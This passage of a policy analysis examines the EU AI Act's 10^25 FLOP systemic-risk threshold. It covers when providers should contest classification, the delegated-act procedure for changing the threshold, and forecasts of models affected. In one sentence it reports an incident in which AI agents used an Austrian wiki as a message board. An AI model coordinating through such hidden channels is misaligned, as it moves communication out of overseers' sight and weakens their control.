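- p is the chance that the Commission accepts the arguments.
- S is the yearly saving if it does.
- T is the number of years for which the provider will still offer the model after the decision.
- K is the cost of the contest.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a company has no other model in the class. Each year it would spend €2 million on eight extra employees, at €250,000 each, and €2 million on outside evaluators and security, so S is €4 million. It expects to offer the model for another year and a half after the decision, so it could save €6 million. Preparing the arguments costs €500,000, so contesting is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 8%.

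The result is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Possible saving | Cost of contesting | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €6 million | €0.5 million | 8% |
| The decision takes six months longer | €4 million | €0.5 million | 13% |
| The company already has a stronger model in the class, so S is €1 million | €1.5 million | €0.5 million | 33% |
| The company pays for a large extra trial model | €6 million | €3.4 million | 56% |

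The last row uses the trial run of 10^24 FLOP that would have strengthened the Maltese-language consortium's forecast. If the consortium's full run of 1.4×10^25 FLOP costs €40 million, the trial costs about €2.9 million. The best available evidence can therefore cost more than the contest is worth, especially for providers whose models are close to the leading ones, because they need that evidence most.

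The calculation leaves out the benefits that matter most to some open-source providers. An open model that leaves the class regains the open-source exemptions and, more importantly, its provider no longer has to show that it has dealt with systemic risks before releasing the weights. For a company whose whole business depends on open release, this may justify contesting the classification even when a comparison of staff costs alone would not.

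### What contesting costs

Contesting means disclosing the model's architecture, data curation and training methods, though the AI Office can ask any provider of a systemic-risk model for most of the same information. It also means disclosing forecasts, the results of disappointing trial models and a signed statement that the product trails its competitors. The Commission must keep these additional disclosures confidential. If the dispute reaches the General Court, however, there will be a public judgment, and the provider will have to ask for redactions. A company that is raising money may not want its statement about trailing competitors to become public.

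Delay is harder to estimate. The unit responsible for the new powers had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Those employees also deal with incidents at the leading laboratories, so they are unlikely to prioritise a notification from a company that argues its model is unremarkable.

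The Commission has published no decisions from which to calculate a success rate. The burden of proof, the high standard and the lack of an intermediate investigation all make rejection more likely, but the odds probably differ enormously between providers. A provider should have a good chance if its finished model trails the leaders by two years on every hard test, but has almost no chance if it relies on a forecast that puts its model a few months behind.

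The Act does not penalise a provider for contesting unsuccessfully, and the provider has to file the notification and prepare for the duties either way. A provider with a clear gap and no other model classified as having systemic risk should therefore usually contest, while keeping the cost down. If the gap is small, the money is better spent on compliance.

### The alternatives

The simplest alternative to contesting is to accept the classification and sign the Code. For signatories, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, and it may take this into account when it sets a fine. Providers that don't sign have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis against the Code. A provider can also sign and still contest the classification, following the Code while the Commission considers its arguments. If it wins, it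 may keep whichever commitments its customers value.

Training below the threshold avoids both the duties and the need to contest the classification. The developer of the model at 1.03×10^25 FLOP would have to cut compute by about 3%, and the consortium, at 1.4×10^25, by about 29%. Even the larger cut would make the model only modestly less capable. In the scaling-law paper that the Commission cites, loss falls roughly in proportion to compute to the power of −0.05 when developers balance model size and data well, so cutting compute by 29% raises the loss by less than 2%.

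Accepting the limit might be worthwhile for a provider that would otherwise spend €500,000 arguing its case and wait months for a decision. But the limit continues to apply afterwards, and the Commission can still designate a popular model below the threshold.

Talking to the AI Office is the least burdensome option. The Guidelines encourage "close informal cooperation" during training, particularly for models with systemic risk. Some providers have already benefited from such contact. Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission left them out of its first formal requests for information in August 2026 because it had been in very close contact with them for months.

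A provider could use a meeting to find out which comparison models and tests the Office considers relevant, which it cannot learn from the Guidelines. It should keep a written record of the meeting but not rely on it too heavily. An official's encouraging remark does not bind the Commission, and EU courts protect a company's expectations only if it received precise and unconditional assurances. The two-week period also keeps running during the talks.

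### Practice to date

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one. Trade secrets could justify leaving unreleased models off the list, but hardly products that companies advertise.

Outsiders therefore have to guess which models are classified as posing systemic risk. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol as systemic-risk models because of their size and technical advances.

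There seems to be no public count of notifications either, but some companies clearly act as if their models were classified as systemic-risk. Only providers of such models have to file incident reports with the Commission, and OpenAI filed one about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The August requests are the best evidence of how the AI Office works. They had two strands. The first concerned safety and security, and Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that it went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission wanted to know:

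- how they protect a model from theft, by people or by an AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor use after release.

The second set of requests, on copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies. Cornelißen gives that number for all the requests, which makes it look as if the security requests went to more companies than they probably did. Virkkunen did not name any recipients.

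According to Mätzler, the document was titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that if a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one, and ignoring that can lead to a fine. Wrong or misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

A provider that is asked about Article 55 but believes its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class should say so in its reply. Answering without raising the objection would make a later contest look like an afterthought.

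*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and where they had affected the EU. None of the reported requests concerned a contested classification.

No contest under Article 52(2) appears to have become public so far, nor does any acceptance, rejection or court case about one. Several providers could still have contested without outsiders knowing, because notifications are confidential and the Commission need not publish its decisions on them. Only a court case would be hard to miss, because the EU's Official Journal carries a notice of every new action.

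Still, few providers are likely to contest their classification. The companies with the most models above the threshold are the leading ones, and they cannot credibly argue that their models are less capable than the most advanced ones. Until August 2026 the Commission could not impose fines, and Mätzler describes its supervision up to then as very cooperative, so a provider with doubts about its status had little reason to contest it. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

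Some companies that could contest may not be notifying at all. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of its training data. Several Chinese companies have released strong models recently, but the Dublin researchers found a public summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. If a company doesn't publish a summary, which anyone can check, it may well not submit a confidential notification either.

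A provider near the compute threshold can also avoid a contest by giving an estimate just below it, such as 9.8×10^24 FLOP, which nobody is currently likely to check. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, the Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluations. If the EU does so, more providers may have to make the difficult argument about their models' capabilities instead.

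### Models whose providers have reason to contest

The best candidates for contesting the classification are models that were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and have since fallen behind the frontier. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) named three models then regarded as frontier models that Epoch AI put above the threshold: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral AI's Large 2. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, is a similar case. Newer models have overtaken all four by a wide margin. All four also reached the market before August 2025, so their providers could submit real test results instead of forecasts.

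Contesting the classification would be nearly pointless for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired in October 2025, and for o1, because OpenAI has much stronger models in the systemic-risk class and would save little by removing it.

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B are public, so Meta cannot retire the model as Anthropic retired its own, and Meta can do little about risks from copies that other people run. Removing the systemic-risk classification would end a duty that is hard to perform. The model's high training compute counts against removal, but the measured gap between it and today's leading models should outweigh that.

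Meta would not regain the open-source exemptions, though. The Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain separate permission, and the European Commission lists limits based on user numbers among the terms that disqualify a licence.

Mistral has fewer resources than its American competitors, so the saving would matter more to it. Large 2 would not qualify for the exemptions either, because its public licence covers only research and non-commercial use. Mistral has signed the Code, which suggests it has already accepted much of the work. Its newer models may give it a better reason to contest. If Mistral Medium 3.5 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, its 17-point gap to the leader on MMLU-Pro would be a reasonable start for a capability argument, but only if harder tests showed a similar gap.

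To meet the August 2027 deadline for older models, Meta or Mistral would have to run its comparisons that spring.

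## How the Commission can change the threshold

The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, or add test scores to it, by delegated act, without a new law. If it raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 would fall outside the presumption without their providers having to contest it. The Commission has not used this power so far. The threshold in the text consolidated at 27 July 2026 is still 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission does not appear to have published a draft act to change it.

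### What Article 51(3) allows

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could make a change necessary.

Article 51(3) refers loosely to "thresholds" in paragraphs 1 and 2, but paragraph 1 contains no number and paragraph 2 contains only the compute figure. In practice, that figure is the only threshold the Commission can amend.

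Under the EU treaties, the Commission can use a delegated act to change only non-essential parts of a law, and the word "supplement" suggests adding to what is there. The Commission could therefore add a benchmark alongside the compute figure, but it would probably need new legislation to abolish the compute presumption or redefine high-impact capabilities. Raising the figure to 10^30 would effectively abolish the presumption, so it would also invite the objection that the Commission had exceeded its delegated power.

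The Commission also needs to justify the change by the state of the art, as Article 51(3) requires. A delegated act that openly relied on the AI Office's workload or European companies' costs would be easier to challenge in court. The Commission could make much the same point permissibly by arguing that if a hundred models exceed the threshold, most of them can hardly be among the most advanced.

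The word "shall" in Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to change the threshold, but only once a change is necessary, and the Commission is the first judge of that. Neither the article nor recital 111, which calls for adjustment over time, sets a deadline. In 2015 the General Court ruled, in a case brought by Sweden, that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but that law had set a fixed date. Without a deadline, a member state that sued over Article 51(3) would have to show that the 10^25 threshold is so clearly out of date that the Commission has no choice but to change it. That is hard to show while experts disagree about whether the figure should go up or down.

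A provider has even less chance of forcing a change to the threshold. Private parties can generally sue only over a failure to adopt a measure that would concern them directly and individually, and a threshold applies to everyone.

The Commission can also change which models meet the threshold informally, by revising its Guidelines on what counts as training compute. It can do this at any time, and neither Parliament nor the Council can veto the revision. If it stopped counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data, the borderline model's total would fall from 1.03×10^25 to 9.9×10^24 FLOP, and the presumption would no longer apply to it, with no change to Article 51.

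### From consultation to entry into force

The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the procedure for a delegated act:

1. The Commission consults experts whom the member states have designated. It has to hear them but does not have to follow their advice. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
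3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. An objection from either one stops it.

Parliament and the Council can accept or reject the delegated act containing the Commission's new threshold, but they cannot amend it. Under the treaties, an objection requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of member states in the Council, so one or two large countries cannot block a change by themselves.

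Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold at any time. A revocation leaves existing delegated acts in force, so the threshold would stay at its current figure until the legislators changed the Act. Otherwise the power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on it nine months before that period ends, around the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end of the period. The Digital Omnibus amended Article 97 in July 2026 but left the power over the threshold in place.

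The timing matters most for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, whose providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a threshold of 10^26 were in force by then, providers of older models between 10^25 and 10^26 might never have to take on the systemic-risk duties. Allowing a few weeks for publication, the Commission would have to adopt the delegated act by about early April 2027, or by early January if Parliament or the Council took the extra three months. These providers would be unwise to wait for the outcome, because they would need that spring to prepare their test results for a contest.

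### What the Commission has done so far

A change to the threshold has been on the Commission's agenda since at least the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, together with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. Article 52(2) already provides a similar mechanism, and the Guidelines, published twelve days before Bertuzzi's report, explain how to use it. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital law, which is consistent with the Omnibus not amending Article 51.

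The Commission's priorities for 2026, set out in an internal note that February, included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Both LexisNexis and Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down the list. A change to the compute threshold therefore looked more likely than a change to the criteria in Annex XIII, which the Commission can also amend by delegated act.

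The Commission can review the threshold without changing it. Two months later, it had still not committed to an update, although experts and national governments had urged one and observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called the threshold outdated because it reflects the technology of 2023.

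### Where 10^25 came from and how many models exceed it

The Act does not explain why its drafters chose 10^25. Erben and colleagues think they probably wanted to capture the most advanced models of the time, and public estimates fit that explanation. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 5×10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra that December, the same month EU negotiators agreed on the Act. The threshold is a round number just below both estimates, and few other models exceeded it then. It therefore reflects which models were most advanced in 2023, and nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that point.

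Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it cannot rule out. The newest entries on its list date from mid-2025, so the number must be higher now. Providers have to notify the AI Office of such models, so it should have the best current count, but it has not published one.

The count of 33 is itself uncertain. Epoch AI marks only nine of the estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own checks. An error of that size could mean that a model estimated at 2×10^25 FLOP is actually below the threshold.

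Forecasts vary even more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the number of models above the EU threshold up to 2028, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number above 10^26 FLOP up to 2030.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 |
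| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | 2030 | 235 (61 to 528) |

The first range is too wide to be of much use for planning. Epoch AI's figures cover only notable models that involve a new large training run, so they leave out many lesser ones. They also assume that the largest training runs keep growing about 4.6-fold a year. Still, under all the forecasts, a fixed threshold will capture more and more models, including many that are far behind the most advanced ones.

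### Two trends that pull in opposite directions

The main argument for lowering the threshold is that developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year, using a single scale to compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach would take about 2.8×10^23 FLOP two years later.

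Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown four- to five-fold a year, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Both trends in the table start from 10^25 at the end of 2023, using the sixfold figure for efficiency and 4.6-fold for growth.

| End of | Compute for a capability that cost 10^25 FLOP in 2023 | 10^25 FLOP scaled up with the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2024 | 1.7×10^24 | 4.6×10^25 |
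| 2025 | 2.8×10^23 | 2.1×10^26 |
| 2026 | 4.6×10^22 | 9.7×10^26 |

After three years the two figures differ by a factor of about 21,000. The lower one is below 10^23, the Commission's rule of thumb for whether a model is general-purpose. Both columns are rough, since they extrapolate an uncertain average over three years, but they show that the Commission must decide what the threshold is for before updating it.

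The threshold would have to fall if its purpose were to catch every model that can do a particular kind of harm. But the Act compares a model with the current leaders, so one that merely equals GPT-4 no longer has high-impact capabilities, however little it cost to train. This favours the right-hand column, in which the threshold follows the largest training runs. However, that column assumes that a developer needs a run close to the largest ones to match the leading models. If an efficient developer can match them with a tenth of the compute, the threshold will miss that developer's model.

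Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would bring in efficient new models, but also weak models from several years ago that nobody worries about. Erben and colleagues suggest that the rules might then need a cut-off based on when a model was developed, which would complicate them considerably. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort and deal with capable low-compute models by other means, such as designation.

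They give two further reasons for a higher figure. One is that society adapts. A model that finds simple software flaws is less of a threat once companies use better models to fix those flaws first. This argument seems plausible for software but is weaker for biological weapons, where defences take much longer to build. The other reason is that the regulator has limited capacity. Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028 comes to between three and nine models for each of the 36 people that Stan counted in the AI Office's evaluation unit, though companies will have retired some of those models by then.

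### The proposal to move to 10^26

In 2025 Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argued that 10^25 already captured too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a compute threshold works best when it singles out the ten to twenty most advanced models. Most of the models then known would have fallen below the new threshold. Of the 33 on Epoch AI's list, 25 have a numerical compute estimate, and only two exceed 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26.

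The experts also want twice-yearly reviews of how many models the threshold captures, how much recent models have improved and how far efficiency has advanced. Because the largest runs roughly double in six months, the new threshold would have to anticipate that growth. The experts suggest publishing a projected range in advance, so that a rule change does not surprise a developer in the middle of a training run. Elsewhere in the study, they lean towards a permanent expert body that could call for a change at any time.

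Neither version fits Article 97 very well. Consultation comes first, and the objection period then takes three months unless Parliament and the Council both waive it. With two reviews a year, work on the next figure would begin almost as soon as the last one took effect.

Another of their options is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. With Grok-3 as the largest run, the threshold would be 4.6×10^25 FLOP, and six of the 25 models would exceed it. Those six include Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in 2023, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far better model from 2025 that Epoch AI puts at 3.4×10^25. But the method keeps the number of models manageable. Epoch AI expects about 11 notable models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run by 2030, though its scenarios range from 3 to 56.

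The experts acknowledge that developers could not plan around a moving threshold, that it would take no account of efficiency, and that leading laboratories could influence it through what they choose to disclose. For example, a company that announced a single run of 10^28 FLOP would raise the threshold to 10^27 FLOP for all models, including its own smaller ones.

### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

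Companies rarely publish their training compute, so in 2025 the experts relied largely on estimates. Anthropic disclosed some information about its own models on 4 December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less.

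According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes post-training. It may still leave out some of what the EU counts, such as private synthetic data, so the total under the Guidelines could be higher. A reply to the post points out that the word "most" in Anthropic's statement leaves room for the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26.

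Even so, the disclosure weakens the case for the 10^26 proposal. A threshold at that level might cover the strongest Claude models, but it would miss others that were at the frontier when they came out. Those models could still belong in the systemic-risk class, but their provider would not have to notify anyone, and the Commission would have to prove their capabilities itself. That would take up much of the staff time that a higher threshold is supposed to save.

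The disclosure also undermines the reasoning behind the proposal. In 2025, Erben and colleagues tentatively concluded that training compute was growing faster than efficiency, and they warned that the threshold might have to come down if efficiency began to grow faster. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency is growing sixfold, compared with four- to fivefold for compute. Kaplan likewise attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

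Anthropic has lowered the threshold it recommends. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had treated 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. The advice is therefore not obviously self-serving, although a company of Anthropic's size can bear the cost of compliance more easily than a small laboratory can. The EU could not copy it directly, because the Act's presumption applies to developers of every size. Adding a test of company size would probably exceed the Commission's power, because size has nothing to do with the state of the art.

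On this evidence, staying at 10^25 looks better than moving to 10^26, because the provider of a weak model above the threshold can contest the classification, while a strong model below it may escape the duties until the Commission notices it and builds a case. Contesting costs money and nobody has publicly tried it yet, so providers of weak models still bear a burden. A smaller increase would relieve some of them with less risk of missing strong models. Raising the threshold to 2×10^25, for example, would exclude nine of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list, including Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and the first Mistral Large. All nine are far behind today's leaders. But the Commission would first need to know how much compute the most efficient frontier models used, which it can find out from their notifications.

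### Adding a measure of capability

Article 51(3) also lets the Commission add benchmarks, and the effect would depend on how it combined them with compute.

| Rule | Which models it would cover | Effect on contests |
|---|---|---|
| High compute *or* a high score | Efficient models join those above the compute threshold | Some providers would have to explain away a high score |
| High compute *and* a high score | Only strong models with large training runs | Weak models would rarely need to contest |
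| High compute, with a low score as a defence | The same models as now, until they take the tests | Providers would know what score they need |

Hobbhahn and colleagues' combined score could be used in any of the three rules, and Vanschoren's proposal would add safety tests. The third rule would change the presumption least and help contesting providers most, because they now have to guess which tests and what gap will satisfy the Commission. The second would reduce the number of models covered, but it would miss efficient frontier models, as a compute threshold alone does.

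Any fixed pass mark would soon become outdated, as the mark based on GPT-4o did. With the scale that Ho and colleagues built, a regulator could replace an easy test with a harder one and still compare new results with old ones, but it would have to keep raising the pass mark as the leading models improved.

A newer candidate is pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before reinforcement learning. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. It would have some appeal as an indicator under Article 51(3), because developers can forecast it before a training run and it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Kaplan agrees that it is an excellent research tool but objects that it ignores reinforcement learning, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.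 DeepSeek's V3 and R1 illustrate the first objection. They have the same pretraining loss because they share a base model, but R1 scores well above V3 on MMLU-Pro.

Another disadvantage of capability measures is that a developer can only forecast a test score before training starts, though it already knows roughly how much compute it will use. If scores alone triggered the notification, the AI Office might learn of an open model only shortly before its weights were public. Providers would benefit from the delay because they could contest the classification with real results, but the loss of early warning would be serious for the regulator. That loss is probably the best reason to add benchmarks to the compute threshold rather than replace it.

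### The case against any compute threshold

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so people who rely on a threshold overestimate how well they can predict what a model of a given size will do. Erben and colleagues, who support thresholds, describe a scenario that would prove such critics right. If companies stopped training larger base models and kept improving existing ones with post-training that uses little compute, capabilities could rise substantially while total compute hardly increased. Lowering the threshold would not help, because it would cover many more models without singling out the advanced ones. In 2025 the experts saw no sign of this shift.

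Anthropic's figures show capable models trained with less compute than outsiders had assumed, but a run of several times 10^25 FLOP is still far beyond most developers. Kaplan also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The figures do weaken the idea that a large training total reliably identifies the leader. backslashN is more pessimistic about international agreements that rely on monitoring big computing clusters, because dangerous models may soon need too little compute for such monitoring to catch them.

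How much this criticism matters depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models for notification and closer examination, and they expect regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. Article 51(2) comes close to this because a provider can contest the result, but the full systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission examines the case. The criticism would be much weaker if crossing the threshold triggered only the notification, and the other duties applied once the Commission had examined the model. That would require amending the Act.

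### How a change would affect a provider

A new threshold would affect providers differently depending on how far their cases had progressed. Neither Article 51 nor Article 97 contains transitional rules, so much of the following table is based on general principles. The delegated act could resolve the uncertain points.

| Provider's position | The threshold rises above the model's compute | The threshold falls |
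|---|---|---|
| Contesting, no decision yet | The presumption ends, and the contest may be unnecessary | The model exceeds the threshold by more, which weakens the case |
| Won | The acceptance no longer matters much | The acceptance should remain valid |
| Lost | The model probably leaves the class, but the provider should ask for confirmation | No change |
| Designated under Annex XIII | The designation stands | No change |
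| Below the old threshold | No change | The provider may have to notify, and can then contest |

A provider whose rebuttal has failed is in the most uncertain position. Suppose the Commission rejects the arguments for the model at 1.03×10^25 FLOP in July 2027, and a threshold of 2×10^25 enters into force that October. The rejection established only that the provider had failed to rebut the presumption, not that the model has high-impact capabilities. Once the presumption is gone, the provider can therefore argue that the model no longer belongs in the systemic-risk class. That argument would be much weaker if the Commission had also found that the model was among the most advanced. The provider should write to the AI Office and keep performing the systemic-risk duties until it has an answer. Whatever the answer, the Commission could still fine the provider for a breach between April and October,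 because the new threshold would not excuse it.

If the Commission raises the threshold while a provider is waiting for a decision, the burden of proof shifts to the Commission. Lowering the threshold works against the provider, because under the Guidelines the Commission weighs how far a model exceeds it. A model that is 3% above a threshold of 10^25 is at more than ten times a threshold of 10^24. The provider should answer that a lower threshold captures more ordinary models, so exceeding it is weaker evidence that any one of them poses a systemic risk.

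If the Commission has accepted a provider's arguments against classification, a lower compute threshold is unlikely to affect that decision, because it does not change the facts behind it. A new benchmark is more of a risk. If the Commission accepted a forecast of weak results and then adopted a minimum score that the finished model exceeds, the model would meet a new condition for classification, and the provider should notify the Commission again.

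Providers newly covered by a lower threshold would have to act quickly, because the two-week notification period could start as soon as it was certain that the act lowering the threshold would enter into force. Many of them would at least have models that were already finished and could be tested.

The prospect of a higher threshold also makes a contest less valuable. In the earlier example, contesting was worthwhile if the chance of success was above about 8%. If a higher threshold would end the classification a year after the decision anyway, the contest saves €4 million instead of €6 million, and the chance must be above about 13%, which is still low enough to go ahead. Because there is no draft act yet and the objection period lasts three to six months after adoption, a provider that has to notify in early 2027 should plan for the 10^25 threshold.
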